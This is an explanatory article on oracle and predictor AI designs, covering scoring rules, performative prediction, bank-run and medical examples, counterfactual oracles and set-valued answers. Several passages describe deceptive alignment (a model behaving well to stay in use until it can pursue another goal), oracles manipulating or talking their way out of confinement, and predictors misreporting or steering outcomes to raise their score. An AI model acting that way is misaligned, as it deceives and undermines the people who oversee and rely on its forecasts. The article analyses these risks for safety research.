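# Asking AI systems to predict the results of possible actions so that a human can choose among them

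## The proposal and the basic ideas it uses

An AI system could predict the results of possible actions and leave the choice among them to a human. This is one of the older proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. The AI would report what would probably happen under each option but take no actions of its own, so people would benefit from its knowledge of the world without giving it power to act there. Whether this works depends a good deal on how developers reward the forecasts. Statisticians and economists had studied rewards for human forecasters for decades before AI researchers took up the question.

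### How the arrangement works

The *principal* is the person or body that receives the forecasts and chooses the action. The *predictor* is the AI system that makes the forecasts, though in older papers it is usually a human expert. Suppose the principal is a city council that wants to stop a river from flooding the city centre. It has two plans, A and B, and money for one. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25, but only the predictor knows this. These probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm on choosing actions by forecast. Hudson (2024) reuses them in *Joint Scoring Rules*, where the predictor is an AI.

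The council first lists its *candidate actions*, here A and B. For each action, the predictor gives a *conditional forecast*, which is a probability distribution over outcomes given that the council takes that action. If the only outcomes are success and failure, each forecast is one number, the probability of success, and an honest predictor reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. A useful forecast would cover much more, such as the cost and how many households would have to move. The council then chooses by a *decision rule*. The obvious rule is to take the action whose forecast it likes best, here A. The city builds A, and over the next few wet winters the centre floods or stays dry. Someone then scores the forecast for A against what happened. The score is the predictor's reward or, if developers are still training the model, the signal they use to adjust it.

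When the human chooses plan A over plan B, nobody finds out what plan B would have done. The forecast for B therefore can't be checked against an actual result, even though it helped to settle the choice.

People have tried the same procedure without AI. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) analyses markets in which experts predict the effects of each possible action, and a decision maker reviews the predictions and then chooses an action.

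### What it is not

An AI agent would pick a plan itself and hire the contractors. An AI that only recommends would just output "build A". Like a predictor, it leaves the action to the council, but it must rank the outcomes by some standard to reach its recommendation, and the council doesn't see that ranking. A predictor gives the council forecasts and lets it rank the outcomes itself. Two councils with identical forecasts could reasonably choose differently. One might choose plan A because it offers the best chance of a dry centre, while the other might reject it because it would mean knocking down the old quarter.

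A reward model is more similar to the proposed predictor. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People rate the language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The second model, the reward model, predicts how much people would approve of an output. For plan A it might return 7 out of 10, a number that combines what the plan would do with how much people would like it, and the council could not separate the two. Hudson notes that the methods can be used together. When a system can take only one action, people cannot observe what the alternatives would have done, so they may have to give their feedback on predicted outcomes.

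In another version, no human is involved when the choice is made. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. A separate predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and the surrounding software allows the installation only if those estimates meet preset safety thresholds. People make their decision earlier and in general terms, when they set the thresholds.

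### From oracles to predictive models

The idea goes back to *oracle AI*, an AI system that only answers questions. The entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that an AI far more intelligent than people would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, and that nobody knew how to give it good ones. An oracle looked like a smaller problem, though still not a small one. The paper discusses methods of control such as physical isolation, the risk that the oracle talks its keepers into something, and which questions are safe to ask. The arrangement with the council is a narrow kind of oracle, since every question has the form "what happens if we do this?"

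By 2023, researchers had real systems to consider in large language models, which developers first train to predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that it makes sense to regard such models as predictors of the world as seen through "cameras", the processes that produced their data. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events become web pages and web pages become training text. Prompting the model amounts to asking what this camera would show, given that it has already shown the prompt.

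Hubinger and colleagues do not, however, recommend using such a model directly to choose actions. A model trained on camera footage predicts footage, so a principal who always takes the action whose predicted footage shows the happiest people could choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. Similarly, a forecast that the river gauge will stay low is of little use to the council if the plan would break the gauge. Hubinger and colleagues think planning by forecast would probably require some access to the model's *latent knowledge*, meaning what it represents about the world but does not show in its forecast. Their main proposal is instead to have the model predict useful human work, such as the research people would write on AI safety.

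The newest version of the idea again includes choosing among actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates honestly predicting what agents and actions will bring about from being an agent that picks its predictions for their effects. The paper describes work on oracles as an attempt to contain a finished superintelligence, and proposes instead to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. It does this through *consequence-invariant training*, in which no update or selection depends on the real-world effects of the model's own deployed outputs. The design is still incomplete, because one stage has to sort raw text into facts about the world and things that somebody claimed, and the paper lists what that stage must achieve but gives no algorithm. Its guarantees also don't prevent anyone from building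 the finished predictor into an agent.

### The case for predictors over agents

An agent that acts for the council needs a goal that covers everything the council cares about, including the dry centre, the budget, the old quarter, and things nobody thought to mention. Writing such a goal is a famously difficult part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A predictor doesn't need such a goal, because its developer can score forecasts for accuracy alone. The scoring formula can treat success and failure alike, so, as Hudson points out, nobody has to establish preferences over all the outcomes. The council applies its values only at the end, when it compares two forecasts. This is a far smaller task than ranking every possible future in advance, though it assumes that the council understands the forecasts.

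The other main argument concerns what training is likely to produce. A model that does well in training may have learned the intended goal, or it may have a different goal and behave well only to stay in use until it can pursue that goal. Researchers call the second possibility *deceptive alignment*. The two models behave the same on the training examples, so which one training produces may depend on which is simpler. Both need a detailed picture of the world to perform well, so Hubinger and colleagues ask how much more it takes to specify the goal once the model has that picture. "Predict the next observation" takes almost nothing more, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot, because the specification must include where in the world those preferences are and how to compute them. A deceptive model with a very simple goal would therefore have a large advantage in simplicity over a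 model that truly aims at human preferences, but a much smaller one over a model that truly aims at prediction.

The order in which a model learns things supports the same conclusion. A model may learn a crude stand-in for the intended goal early in training. This becomes dangerous if the model still has the stand-in when it becomes capable enough to understand what its training rewards. A simple intended goal leaves less time for that to happen.

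Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "predict the next observation" doesn't specify which observations, or from which camera, and that the model has to carry its answer over to situations it never met in training. Specifying the camera makes the goal somewhat less simple, which weakens the argument because it relies on that simplicity. They also concede that a power-seeking goal could turn out to be a compact substitute for a good specification. They conclude that this is the easiest problem of its kind that they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive, but expect that it could still be quite difficult.

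Bengio and colleagues start from how training can turn AI systems into agents. Training on human text plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Both push a system towards influencing the world, and a predictor trained differently might avoid both pressures. Whether a particular predictor's reports will match its beliefs still depends on the details of its reward.

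### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a reward for the predictor. Let *p* be the probability of success that the predictor reports, and *q* the probability that it believes. Write S(*p*, success) and S(*p*, failure) for the reward after each result. The predictor's expected score is then

E(*p*, *q*) = *q* × S(*p*, success) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, failure).

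The rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, *p* = *q*. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that most recent work treats them as penalties and reverses the inequality. Changing the sign does not affect the incentives.

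Some natural formulas fail the test. Suppose the council scores the predictor by the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the city builds plan B, an honest report of a 0.25 chance of success scores 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 on average. A report of 0, meaning that B is certain to fail, scores 0.75 on average, so the predictor does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

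The *logarithmic rule* gives a score equal to the logarithm of that same probability, which is ln *p* after a success and ln(1 − *p*) after a failure. Suppose the city builds plan A, whose true probability of success is 0.5. An honest report scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693 either way. A report of 0.2 scores ln 0.2 ≈ −1.609 if the plan succeeds and ln 0.8 ≈ −0.223 if it fails, for an average of −0.916. The low report scores better than the honest one if the plan fails, but it scores worse by a larger margin if the plan succeeds. In general, the expected score changes with the report at the rate *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). This rate is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *q*, so only the honest report gives the highest expected score.

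The *quadratic rule*, or Brier score, gives a score of −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On plan A, the honest report scores −0.25 and the report of 0.2 scores −0.34 on average. The quadratic rule penalizes extreme mistakes less than the logarithmic rule does. A predictor that gives probability 0 to something that then happens loses one point under the quadratic rule and infinitely many under the logarithmic rule.

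Both rules are older than the field of AI. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the quadratic rule to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. The logarithmic rule is now standard in machine learning. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text.

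Strict propriety makes reporting one's beliefs the best policy, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Applying this result to an AI assumes that the system has beliefs for its reports to match, an assumption Oesterheld and colleagues state openly. The result also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption fails in cases of *performative prediction*, where a prediction changes the probability of the predicted outcome.

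### Why predictable events score higher

A strictly proper rule makes honesty the best report on a given event, but an honest predictor can still expect a higher score on some events than on others. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score for an honest report is −0.693 on plan A and 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562 on plan B. The predictor is no more skilled or truthful about plan B, but it scores better there because plan B will probably fail, which makes its outcome easier to predict.

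| True probability of success | Honest predictor's expected logarithmic score | Honest predictor's expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plan A) | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.25 (plan B) | −0.562 | −0.188 |
| 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.090 |
| 0.01 | −0.056 | −0.010 |

The quadratic rule shows why. Its expected score is −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². The first term depends only on the event, so no report can change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the report is honest. For any number of outcomes, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the expected score as the sum of *q*ᵢ² − (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)², where *i* runs over the outcomes. Again the first term does not depend on the report, and its total grows as the probability is concentrated on fewer outcomes.

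Choosing a different scoring formula does not help much. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the true probability *q* is a straight line. An honest predictor gets the highest of these lines at each *q*, so its expected score is convex, curving upward like a bowl. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general theorem that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the honest predictor's expected score is strictly convex. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, that score is lowest at *q* = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. A developer can move this minimum by adding a bonus for success, and the rule stays strictly proper. But then somebody has to decide which outcomes deserve a bonus and how large it should be, and one attraction of using a predictor was avoiding such decisions.

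Meteorologists have long faced this problem, because weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, since a forecaster can score well just because the weather was easy to predict. One remedy is the skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference, such as the historical record for that date, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. But skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper scoring rule, so correcting for difficulty this way can again reward misreporting.

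Unlike a weather forecaster, who has no influence over the climate, the council's predictor influences which plan the city builds, and therefore whether an honest forecast of that plan will score −0.693 or −0.562.

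## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast can change events even when there is no list of options and no single decision maker. People hear the forecast, and their response makes the predicted event more or less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which may push prices up by leading people to buy goods before their cash loses value. A forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win may make that win less likely, if the candidate's supporters then stay at home.

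Economists and philosophers argued about such cases long before AI became a concern. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to 1928, when the question was whether anyone could predict social events at all. The current name, performative prediction, comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, as a promise does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a credit risk model that stops working because customers change their finances to suit it.

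### Reaction functions and fixed points

Let *p* be the probability the predictor announces, and *f*(*p*) the event's probability once people have heard the announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues, who analyse scoring rules in this setting, assume that the predictor knows the reaction function *f* and the principal does not. If nobody reacts, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*, and a strictly proper scoring rule works as before.

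If people do react, the meaning of an honest report is less obvious, because the predictor's belief about the event depends on its own report. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if the predictor still believes it after making it. Such a report is a *fixed point*, a value of *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the reaction function is

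*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces that the probability of a run is 0.1, the probability is 0.1, and the same holds for 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, because it would reassure enough readers to lower the probability to about 0.25. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one had produced, a forecast that started slightly below 0.6 would fall to 0.1, and one that started slightly above 0.6 would rise to 0.9.

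Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. The true probability is therefore 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 if it is not, so every possible forecast is wrong. The forecaster could still be right by giving two separate forecasts, one for distancing and one for no distancing.

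The sudden jump at one half causes this. If *f* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the response, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. Heitzig credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with using this theorem in 1954 to show that a correct public prediction can exist.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

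Even when a fixed point exists, the predictor may score better by reporting something else. The predictor's belief *q* is now *f*(*p*), so its expected score under the quadratic rule becomes

−*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) − (*p* − *f*(*p*))².

The predictor can now change the first term as well as the second, because a different report makes the event more or less predictable.

Suppose the only fixed point is 0.7, and that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two. An honest predictor reports 0.7 and expects a score of −0.2100. A report of about 0.767 raises the true probability to about 0.713 and has an expected score of −0.2073. The event is easier to predict because its probability is further from 0.5, and this raises the expected score slightly more than the five-point error lowers it. Nothing in the scoring rule offsets this small gain.

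The same thing happens at almost any fixed point. If the predictor moves its report away from the fixed point by a small amount *d*, the penalty for misreporting grows with *d*², while the change in predictability grows with *d*. For a small enough *d*, the change in predictability is larger, so a small misreport in the right direction raises the predictor's expected score. The exceptions are fixed points where predictability is at its worst (0.5 for the quadratic rule), fixed points where the reaction is flat, and fixed points at 0 or 1, where the predictor may be unable to move its report in the direction that would help.

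In the bank-run example the incentive is larger and points towards disaster. The table applies the logarithmic rule to it.

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.565 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.538 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.252 |

The best report is about 0.97, which overstates the danger and makes a run very likely. Under the quadratic rule the best report is 1, so the newspaper would announce that the bank is certain to fail and would be wrong about one time in twenty.

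Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is normal. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction that has only that fixed point, but under which some other report scores better. This is possible even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the event's probability. They also show that if the reaction function is random and smooth, then under mild conditions the best-scoring report has probability zero of being a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

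### How large the error can be

The error depends mainly on how strongly people react to the forecast. Let *L* be the steepest slope of the reaction function, so moving the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by at most 10*L* points. For a yes-or-no event, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that the best-scoring report misses the true probability by at most *L*/2 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22*L* under the logarithmic rule. In their simulations, the largest errors reached these limits for slopes up to one half.

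The reported probability can be further from the fixed point, the only honest answer, than from the true probability, because the true probability moves in the same direction as the report. If the true probability moves half as much as the report, the quadratic scoring rule allows a gap of up to 0.25 between the two, but the report can be as much as 0.5 away from the fixed point.

A different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the event has only two outcomes and the rule's designer knows a limit on how sharply the event's probability responds to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such rules by making the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, so that the penalty for misreporting is always large compared with the gain from shifting the event. But this makes the stakes extremely uneven. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy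 near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained this way might predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. They also prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect.

When a forecast has three possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence. The proof relies on the third outcome, which lets the predictor shift probability among the outcomes in a direction that barely affects its score. Some possible audiences would respond to that shift in a way that makes the real outcome easier to predict. This matters for the council because forecasts of what a plan will cost or how many households must move have far more than two possible outcomes.

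To estimate the typical size of errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions for events with five outcomes and scored the predictor by the quadratic rule. In the 948 cases that their program solved in time, the best-scoring report missed the true distribution by 0.100 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five probabilities. Half of the errors were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31). No real audience supplied these reactions, so the simulation doesn't show how wrong a published forecast would be in practice, but it does suggest that large errors can occur without a specially contrived example.

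### Audits

Human experts can get caught if they misreport. For example, a court can demand a bank's internal documents and compare them with what the bank published. Chan adds this possibility to the model. In addition to the usual score, an expert who misreports receives an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the report and the truth.

Chan considers two kinds of reaction. In the first, which Chan calls drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as with inflation. In the second, reversion, an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, as with the overconfident election forecast. In both cases, no finite penalty makes honest reporting optimal under a strictly proper rule, except at special values such as 0.5. The reason is again that the audit penalty is at its minimum when the report is honest, so a small misreport hardly increases it.

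Chan's formula shows how much audits help in the earlier example, where the honest answer was 0.7 and the best report was 0.767. If the expected audit penalty equals the squared gap between the report and 0.7, the best report falls to 0.725. A penalty five times as large lowers it to 0.707. Larger penalties move it closer to 0.7 without ever reaching it.

Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary, regardless of accuracy, and auditing the reports. Only the audit penalty then depends on the report, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. This could work for a human economist, but Chan points out that it is unclear what an audit penalty would be for an AI system. The model also assumes that auditors are more likely to detect a misreport the further it is from the truth, which requires an independent way to know the truth. Auditors may not have one when a forecast looks as plausible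 as the true probability.

### Steering and the choice among true answers

A predictor could also do harm with perfectly accurate forecasts. In the bank-run example, an honest forecast of 0.6 scores −0.673 and an honest forecast of 0.9 scores −0.325, so even a predictor that reported only fixed points would gain by steering towards the more predictable outcome, a 0.9 chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others never scores best among them.

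The special two-outcome rules make the report almost accurate, but they don't solve this problem because they still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. A developer could pick a version that favours 0.1 over 0.9, which would be an easy choice for bank runs. But somebody would have to judge which outcomes are good, as with a bonus for success.

Sometimes the score gives a predictor no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast over another. An honest 0.1 and an honest 0.9 earn the same score under both the logarithmic and the quadratic rule, so an honest predictor could announce either, even though one leaves the bank standing and the other probably destroys it. Heitzig thinks this freedom is the real danger, because a capable system could learn to use whatever rule it has for picking among self-consistent answers for its own purposes.

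Some procedures reach a fixed point without being aimed at influencing anything. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several, including the one in which the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match the last result. Ordinary training may work like this or may reward steering, depending on its details. If it does work like this, the system doesn't choose a fixed point to improve its score, which is an improvement, but the starting forecast determines what happens to the bank. The updates lead to 0.1 from a starting forecast of 0.5 and to 0.9 from one of 0.65.

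### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In medicine, forecasts can cause harm even though the model that makes them has no incentives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre uses a statistical model to predict survival and decides to treat only the patients expected to live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have shorter expected survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most.

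The harm may go unnoticed, as an invented example shows. Suppose that when the centre gave everyone radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Radiotherapy made no difference to the first group, but without it only 20% of the second group survive. After the centre stops treating the second group, the survival rates are 60% and 20%. The model still ranks the patients in the right order, and the difference between the groups has doubled, so a standard check of *discrimination* (how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't) would show an improvement.

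Checking a model's *calibration* means checking whether, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival actually survive. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then the hospital either has not changed treatment or has changed it only for patients to whom it makes no difference. A model that improves care must therefore lose its calibration. Their results assume a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody.

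Retraining the model on new records would not help the patients in this example. The model would learn to predict 20% survival for those with fast-growing tumours, the centre would leave them untreated, and 20% would survive. If the centre treats only patients with a forecast above 50%, then 20% is the only fixed point, because a forecast above 50% would lead to treatment and only 40% would survive. The forecast would be honest and accurate, and people would still die because of it. The centre needed to know whom the treatment would help, but it asked who would live longest.

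*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model might recommend against ECMO for anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival, and so exclude patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival could then get worse because they no longer receive it, and nobody would find out if ECMO later improved enough to save them.

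This makes accuracy a poor measure of whether a forecasting system does good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomised trials that give the model to some care-givers and not others, then compare how their patients fare. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find a related problem in judging a model by the people it has already reached. In the worst case, these people act out its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate on the people its developer can check. They prove that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less it can learn from the world.

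### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast

One way to remove a predictor's incentive to influence people is to reward it only when nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a *counterfactual oracle*. After the oracle writes its answer, a random process determines whether anyone will read it. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally there is an "erasure event", in which nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

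The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so its best answer is whatever would be correct if nobody read it. An unread answer cannot influence the outcome, so the usual guarantee of honesty applies again. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is already zero by the time anyone reads an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to be safe even for an arbitrarily intelligent system that would try to talk its way out of confinement if that increased its reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design does not need a reward function and can also work with a plain sequence predictor.

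One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If the prediction became public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the prediction, but the company earned 7.8 once the prediction was published. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

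For some questions, the right forecast to ask for is the one that assumes nobody will read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. A council that asks how likely the city centre is to flood this winter wants to know the risk if nobody acts on the forecast, so that it can reduce that risk. Similarly, in the Covid example, "Many infections, if nobody hears this" is useful advice even though it turns out false once people act on it.

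The design has practical drawbacks. Somebody must erase some answers, so the city would have to spend the occasional winter without its forecast. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away a real answer.

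Other oracles can also undermine this arrangement. If people would respond to the erasure of one oracle's answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict this and describe a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The AI Alignment Forum essay *underspecification of oracle ai* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they stop the model from accounting for the consequences of its answers. How far they do so depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact.

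Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no. This makes it hard for the system to send a manipulative message, but it would not prevent a bank run, because people read the answer and a bare "yes" may be enough to start one. They warn against asking such an oracle any question where giving an unlikely answer can make that answer likely to come true.

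Heitzig objects to the counterfactual approach as a whole because someone who asks an oracle a question knows they will read the answer. The assumption "I never learn this answer" is therefore false from the start, and if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different world from the one the reader is in. This objection has little force against a flood warning, where the reader wants to know what happens without a response. It is much stronger for an investor in one of the 26 companies, who wants to know what the company will earn now that the prediction is public, so 6 is the wrong number.

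### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig aims to prevent the oracle from choosing among self-consistent answers. He does not try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its information.

Suppose the founder of a start-up asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and it will affect how hard everybody works and how much money the company raises. In Heitzig's example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 is unstable, like 0.6 in the bank run. If the oracle gives no answer, the company succeeds with probability 0.4. If the oracle announced 0.1 or 0.9, the forecast would be accurate, but announcing it would also largely decide whether the company succeeds, and the founder's question gives the oracle no basis for choosing between the two.

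In Heitzig's solution, the oracle reports a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The reaction function must now cover sets as well as single numbers, so *f*(*C*) is the probability of success after the oracle announces the set *C*. In the example, people respond to the middle of the set's range, and the wider the range, the more their uncertainty pulls the probability of success back towards 0.4.

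Requiring only that the result *f*(*C*) be one of the announced values in *C* would not be enough. The set containing only 0.1 passes this test, and so does the set containing only 0.9. These sets have no values in common, so there is no single smallest set that passes, and the oracle would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes but gives no information.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who hears a set may reasonably settle on part of it and act on that part. The announced set should contain every probability that could result from this, and no others. In symbols,

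*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

where *C*′ runs over all the parts of *C*, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that among the sets with this property there is a smallest one, contained in all the others. The oracle reports that set. It exists even if the reaction function jumps, and if nobody reacts to the forecast it shrinks to a single number, the ordinary probability.

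The oracle can build up the set step by step:

1. With no answer, the company succeeds with probability 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set.
2. Announcing 0.40 would lower the probability to about 0.31, so 0.31 goes in as well.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone would give about 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together would give about 0.27, so both of these go in.
4. The oracle keeps adding the reactions to all the parts of the current set until nothing new appears.

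The values move down towards 0.1. Heitzig calculates that the final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points between there and 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and never gets past the tipping point at 0.8.

A founder might reasonably object that this answer leaves out a confident forecast that would also have come true. Heitzig offers an "even-handed" variant that starts with all the fixed points in the set. For the start-up, it gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. Another variant allows only unbroken ranges, which removes the scattered points. Under a mild assumption about how people react, its range runs from the probability without any answer to the fixed point that a reader would reach by asking repeatedly. For the start-up, that would be from 0.1 to 0.4.

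Somebody still has to choose among these versions, but a person can do so openly and before anyone knows what the question will be. This would suit the design of Bengio and colleagues, who leave the choice among fixed points to software outside the predictor. Their predictor treats each possible announcement as imposed from outside and estimates what would follow, so it needs no fixed point itself. The surrounding software then uses criteria that people can audit to select a fixed point or, if none exists, the announcement that comes closest to being one. One criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. Heitzig's rule would make this choice without any judgment of what is harmful, but it produces a set, and the software has to deploy a single output.

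This neutrality makes the answer less useful to the user. If the founder would give up her job only for a chance of success above 0.25, she can't decide from a range of 0.1 to 0.4, and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 is almost uninformative. She needs another rule for acting on a range, such as assuming the worst value in it. Heitzig suggests such a rule for safety checks, where software could use the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to go ahead, refuse or refer the case to someone else. In the Covid example, if policy makers would do nothing without a forecast, the steps above put both 0 and 1 into the set. That is correct, since either could happen depending on what the forecaster says, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to impose distancing.

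Proper scoring rules are also hard to apply to sets. Heitzig avoids this by having an internal network predict a single probability for each possible announcement, while a separate search assembles the set. Ordinary scoring rules can then measure the network's accuracy, but only for the announcement the oracle makes. To construct its answer, the oracle also needs estimates of how people would react to all the other announcements, and no outcome will ever show whether those estimates were right. Heitzig lists how to make them as an open question.

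## What changes when each forecast is tied to an action

The counterfactual oracle and Heitzig's sets both address questions that don't specify how people will respond to the forecast. The council can instead include its response in the question by asking for two conditional forecasts of whether the city centre will flood, one for plan A and one for plan B.

The case for doing this assumes that a forecast affects the outcome only through what the council does, and that each question states exactly what the council does. If both are true, the forecast can't change the outcome once the action is fixed. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the predictor announces about it. The announcement may still change which plan the city builds, as it is meant to. The counterfactual oracle is a special case in which the specified action is to ignore the forecast.

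### When a correct forecast must exist

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give this argument a causal form in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if, for any given action, announcing a different forecast would not change the outcome's probabilities. Writing F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome, this means

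P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The term do(F) means that somebody sets the forecast to F rather than observing it. If the condition holds, P(Y | A) is the only correct conditional forecast, and announcing it cannot make it wrong.

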